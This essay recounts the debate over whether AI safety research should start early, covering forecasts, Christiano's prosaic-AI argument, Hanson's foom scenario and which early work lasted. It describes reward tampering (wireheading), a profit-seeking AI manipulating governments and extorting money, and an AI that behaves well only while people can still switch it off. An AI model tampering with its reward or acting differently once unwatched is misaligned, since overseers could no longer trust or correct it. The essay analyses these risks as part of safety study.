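In a 2015 essay, Alexander answered the objection that the design of future AI was unknown by arguing that some problems affect very broad classes of mind. One is wireheading, or tampering with one's own reward. A program rewarded for curing cancer might change the number that records how many cancers it has cured. The problem could arise in any system that learns from reward, whatever its design. Alexander wanted researchers to understand such problems long before engineers had to solve them, but he did not expect anyone in 2015 to write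 code that would run in an AI of 2075.

Alexander was more than 95% confident that human-level AI would come eventually, that far more capable AI would follow, and that humanity's survival would then depend on that AI's goals. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible and that people should therefore start. His readers mostly accepted the danger but doubted the value of present work, much like the respondents to the 2016 survey.

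Amodei and colleagues avoided having to know how future AI would be designed by looking for the same failures in existing kinds of system. In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" they chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today". Their discussion of side effects shows what researchers could learn this way. Suppose designers want a robot to leave a room undisturbed, so they subtract a penalty *d*(*s*, *s*₀) from its reward, where *d* measures the difference between the room's present state *s* and its starting state *s*₀. If a visitor then puts a bag on a chair, the robot can reduce its penalty by removing the bag, because the penalty covers every change, whoever caused it.

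A better penalty would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The bag can then stay where it is. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, because it may drop the box if it suddenly stops. Both faults lie in the formula, so they would affect any system that pursues it well, and a simulated room is enough to demonstrate them.

Experiments on simple agents could miss the worst failures, or produce remedies that work only on such agents. Amodei and colleagues partly acknowledged this limit when they wrote that an agent might need to be quite sophisticated to exploit its reward in a dangerous way.

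Paul Christiano, a co-author of "Concrete Problems", made a different case in November 2016. He suggested that researchers assume AI would be "prosaic", able to do what people do without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. Such a system would probably learn by reinforcement learning, using far more computing power. Christiano imagined one running a company and learning to maximise its profit. It might sell cheaper products, but it might also manipulate governments and extort money, and nobody knew how to train it to pursue what the shareholders really wanted. Researchers could work on that problem at once, because they already had a rough idea of the system and needed a method of training it.

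Christiano put the chance of prosaic AI at more than 10%. He added that work on it would probably help even if new ideas emerged, because the eventual system would use many of the same techniques. If alignment proved easy, researchers could solve it now and move on. If it proved impossible for prosaic AI, people would need to know early so that they could agree not to build it.

He also calculated the most that researchers could gain by waiting to learn the details. Suppose there are three possible designs, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and each needs a completely different solution. If researchers work on the most likely design, half of their work will be useful on average, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most twice as efficient. In general, the factor is at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely design. This is reassuring when *p* is a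 half, but much less so when *p* is a hundredth, because the factor could then be as high as 100.

That calculation covers only ignorance of the design. Christiano accepted that researchers might work several times more efficiently once they had the AI in front of them, which concedes part of the argument about better tools. Alexander answered that argument by saying that experience with weaker systems could mislead. An AI that people can easily switch off has reason to pursue its goal in ways they approve of, such as looking for new medicines, but it might behave differently once nobody could stop it. If he was right, later researchers would have plenty of data, but all of it would come from systems that were still behaving well, so it would make them more confident without making them safer.

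Alexander addressed the cost by pointing out that a single boxer had just earned ten times as much from one fight as people had ever spent on AI risk. This shows that the sums were small, but donors were not choosing between safety research and boxing. Researchers faced a harder choice, because working on safety meant giving up other research. "Concrete Problems" offers them a better answer to the objection, because a robot that avoids breaking things is useful whether or not advanced AI ever arrives.

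Some of the disagreement also came from treating all early work alike. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2014 that some work on existential risk is worth more when done early and some is worth more later. He recommended more work over the next decade on choosing a direction, improving researchers' abilities and enlarging the group. Ord's advice fits Hanson's point that detailed solutions benefit from later knowledge, but contradicts Hanson's view that it was too early to build a field.

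### Sudden or gradual change

Hanson thought early safety research was worthwhile mainly if change is sudden. In a 2017 blog post he described the scenario that would justify it, which he and others called "foom". In this scenario, a small team finds an improvement to its AI, which helps it find further improvements, and within hours to months the system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined. People could influence the result only before this process began, and nobody would know when it was about to begin.

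Hanson expected that if change was gradual, society would control AI much as it controls organisations. Companies and governments are more powerful than any individual, yet law, competition, social norms and politics mostly keep them in check. People could deal with each problem as it appeared, starting with systems too weak to do great damage.

In the 2019 interview, Hanson showed that the case for early safety work depends on whether AI progress comes in one jump or many small steps. Suppose human-level AI is expected in 200 years. If it could arrive in one jump, with the same chance every year, that chance is about 1 in 200 per year, or about 5% over ten years. Hanson agreed that such odds would justify doing something now. If progress is the sum of many small steps, the total might take 10% more or less time than expected, so AI would arrive between 180 and 220 years from now. The chance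 of it arriving in the next ten years would be practically zero, although the average date is the same.

Hanson thought the gradual picture was more realistic because most innovation consists of many small improvements, such as those in the speed and efficiency of locomotives. He regarded AlphaGo's success as a fairly large jump, but no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

His argument shows that suddenness makes early work more valuable, but not that suddenness is the only good reason to start early. Christiano did not consider foom very likely and still thought alignment research was urgent. A gradual rise in ability could also produce a sudden change in behaviour, as in Alexander's example of an AI that behaves well only while people can stop it. Even gradual change leaves too little time if it takes fewer years than the research. Hanson did not change his mind. In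 *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), he was still asking the question and complained that nobody on the other side had engaged with him for years.

### What the 2016 forecast implied

The 2016 survey can be used to estimate roughly how risky it would be to postpone safety research. Grace and colleagues reported a combined forecast that gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45. A straight line through those two points rises ten percentage points every nine years, which gives an 11% chance within ten years, 22% within 20 and 33% within 30.

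Suppose that useful safety research takes ten years and helps only if researchers finish it before HLMI arrives. If they start in 2016, they have an 11% chance of finishing too late, and waiting until 2026 doubles that chance to 22%. A researcher who looked only at the 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years might overlook this risk and think there were 35 years to spare.

Early work may also become obsolete if HLMI works differently from how researchers assumed. The table shows the chance that research is both finished in time and still useful. It assumes that work started in 2026 never becomes obsolete, which favours waiting.

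| Chance that the early work becomes obsolete | Start in 2016 only | Start in 2026 only | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| 12.5% | 78% | 78% | 88% |
| 25% | 67% | 78% | 86% |
| 50% | 44% | 78% | 83% |
| 90% | 9% | 78% | 79% |

If society can afford only one programme, it should start early only if the chance of obsolescence is below one in eight. Few people in 2016 could have been that confident about how HLMI would work, so on these assumptions Hanson was right to save the money. If society can afford both, the early programme always helps, adding 11 percentage points if it cannot become obsolete, nearly six if the chance of obsolescence is 50%, and one if it is 90%.

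The median respondent gave HLMI a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If finished research would eliminate that risk, a six-point gain would lower the chance of such an outcome by about 1 in 360. If it would eliminate only a tenth of the risk, the reduction would be about 1 in 3,600. Either reduction could justify paying a few dozen researchers for ten years, but not redirecting the whole field.

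The result depends on several other assumptions:

- *Tools.* If better tools cut the later research from ten years to three, researchers could wait until 2023 and still finish in 2026. Even if they waited until 2026, starting early would have added only about three points.
- *Warning.* If clear signs appear at least ten years before HLMI, researchers can wait for them and lose nothing. The table assumes no warning at all.
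- *Wording.* Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance within 20 years and 50% within 122. On that forecast, ten years' delay costs about five points at most.
- *When obsolescence matters.* In the last column, the early programme makes a difference only if HLMI arrives between 2026 and 2036. AI that comes so soon is more likely to use known methods, as Christiano pointed out, so early work is less likely to be obsolete in exactly the cases where it is needed.

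Early safety research can improve the chance of being ready for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) even if it will probably be obsolete by the time HLMI arrives. Suppose the research has a 20% chance of being obsolete if HLMI arrives between 2026 and 2036, and is certain to be obsolete if HLMI arrives later. It would probably turn out to be useless, but it would still add nearly nine percentage points to the chance of being ready.

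Nobody knows when AI will transform the world, so Ord's *Broad Timelines* similarly recommends planning for the whole range of possible dates, with different people's work forming a portfolio. Applied to 2016, this advice supports a small safety research programme at first and a larger one later.

### How the forecasts turned out

Grace and colleagues also collected forecasts for 32 tasks. One was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, including choosing which theorems to prove. The 31 people who answered gave a median forecast of 43.4 years, or late 2059. They expected AI to need about 34 years to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.

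AI settled famous open problems in 2026. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve approximately, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in "The Mathocalypse". In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a December post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record was four in a year.

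People had posed these problems, so the proofs alone don't show that AI could also choose good theorems to prove, as the survey's definition required. But the forecast was wrong by decades on the proving itself. How badly the forecasters reasoned is less clear. If the chance of success was the same every year, a median of 43 years implies about a 15% chance within the first ten. One surprise of that size would be unremarkable among 32 forecasts.

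Researchers' forecasts for the other tasks were too late for some kinds of mental work and too early for at least one kind of physical work. The median forecast for writing a history essay that would earn high grades at school was 9.6 years, or about the start of 2026, but chatbots could write such essays by 2023. The forecast for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee was 5.6 years, or early 2022, but no robot could do that by then.

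The forecast for HLMI itself has not been proved wrong. It put the chance of HLMI by 2025 at 10%, and in December 2026 machines still couldn't do every task better and more cheaply than people. Ng's "hundreds of years" has not strictly been proved wrong either, but it now looks much less plausible. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast had already moved from 2061 to 2047.

The argument that advanced AI was too distant to justify safety research was weak for two reasons. In hindsight, researchers who began a ten-year programme in 2016 would have finished just as AI started to outdo experts at research mathematics. And even in 2016, the field's own forecast gave a 10% chance of AI far more powerful than that within nine years, which was too high to dismiss as science fiction.

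### Which early work lasted

Learning from human preferences is the clearest case of early safety work that carried over to chatbots. The method only requires a person to compare two examples of a system's behaviour and say which is better, so it works on text as well as on simulated robots. The transformer, the design on which chatbots run, dates from 2017, the same year as the paper on preferences. Researchers in 2016 could not have tested a solution on transformers, but this method did not have to be developed on them to work on them later.

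Other results depended more on their original setting. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs about interruption cover two learning algorithms. Developers mostly train chatbots with other algorithms, so the proofs don't directly apply to chatbots, though the definition of safe interruptibility may still be useful. Neural network verification has improved greatly, but the tools still can't handle large language models.

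MIRI's theory of ideal reasoners did not depend on any particular AI design, but it remained a tiny part of safety research and had no obvious role in training chatbots. Such a general theory can be correct without being useful to engineers. It may matter more for the future systems MIRI had in mind, but there is not yet enough evidence to tell.

Christiano's assumption about known methods has held up well. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks that developers train partly by reinforcement learning, as he expected. They first learn from enormous amounts of text, which his 2016 argument did not mention. This record undermines the claim that nobody could do useful work before knowing the design. It doesn't show that the same methods will keep more capable systems safe, and another change of design could still make those methods obsolete.

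The argument about better tools has held up best. Most safety papers, narrowly defined, at the leading conferences came after 2023, when researchers could experiment on capable chatbots. Even the success of learning from preferences is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, because the method scaled up an existing approach. A company that needed it in 2020 could probably have developed it within a year or two. Starting early seems to have saved some time rather than produced results that later researchers would not have found.

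Early work also gave people experience, which a count of surviving methods doesn't include. Dario Amodei, first author on "Concrete Problems", went on to lead Anthropic, one of the companies building the most capable systems. His career gives some support to the case for building a field early, but one career can't show how much the agenda contributed, and critics of such companies may not count it as a success for safety.

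Little evidence from this period supports the objection that safety research took resources from other work. Safety papers, narrowly defined, made up too small a share of the leading conferences in 2019 to have displaced much other work there. Ng's complaint on Quora was about policymakers and other leaders, and he gave no example of resources they had misallocated.
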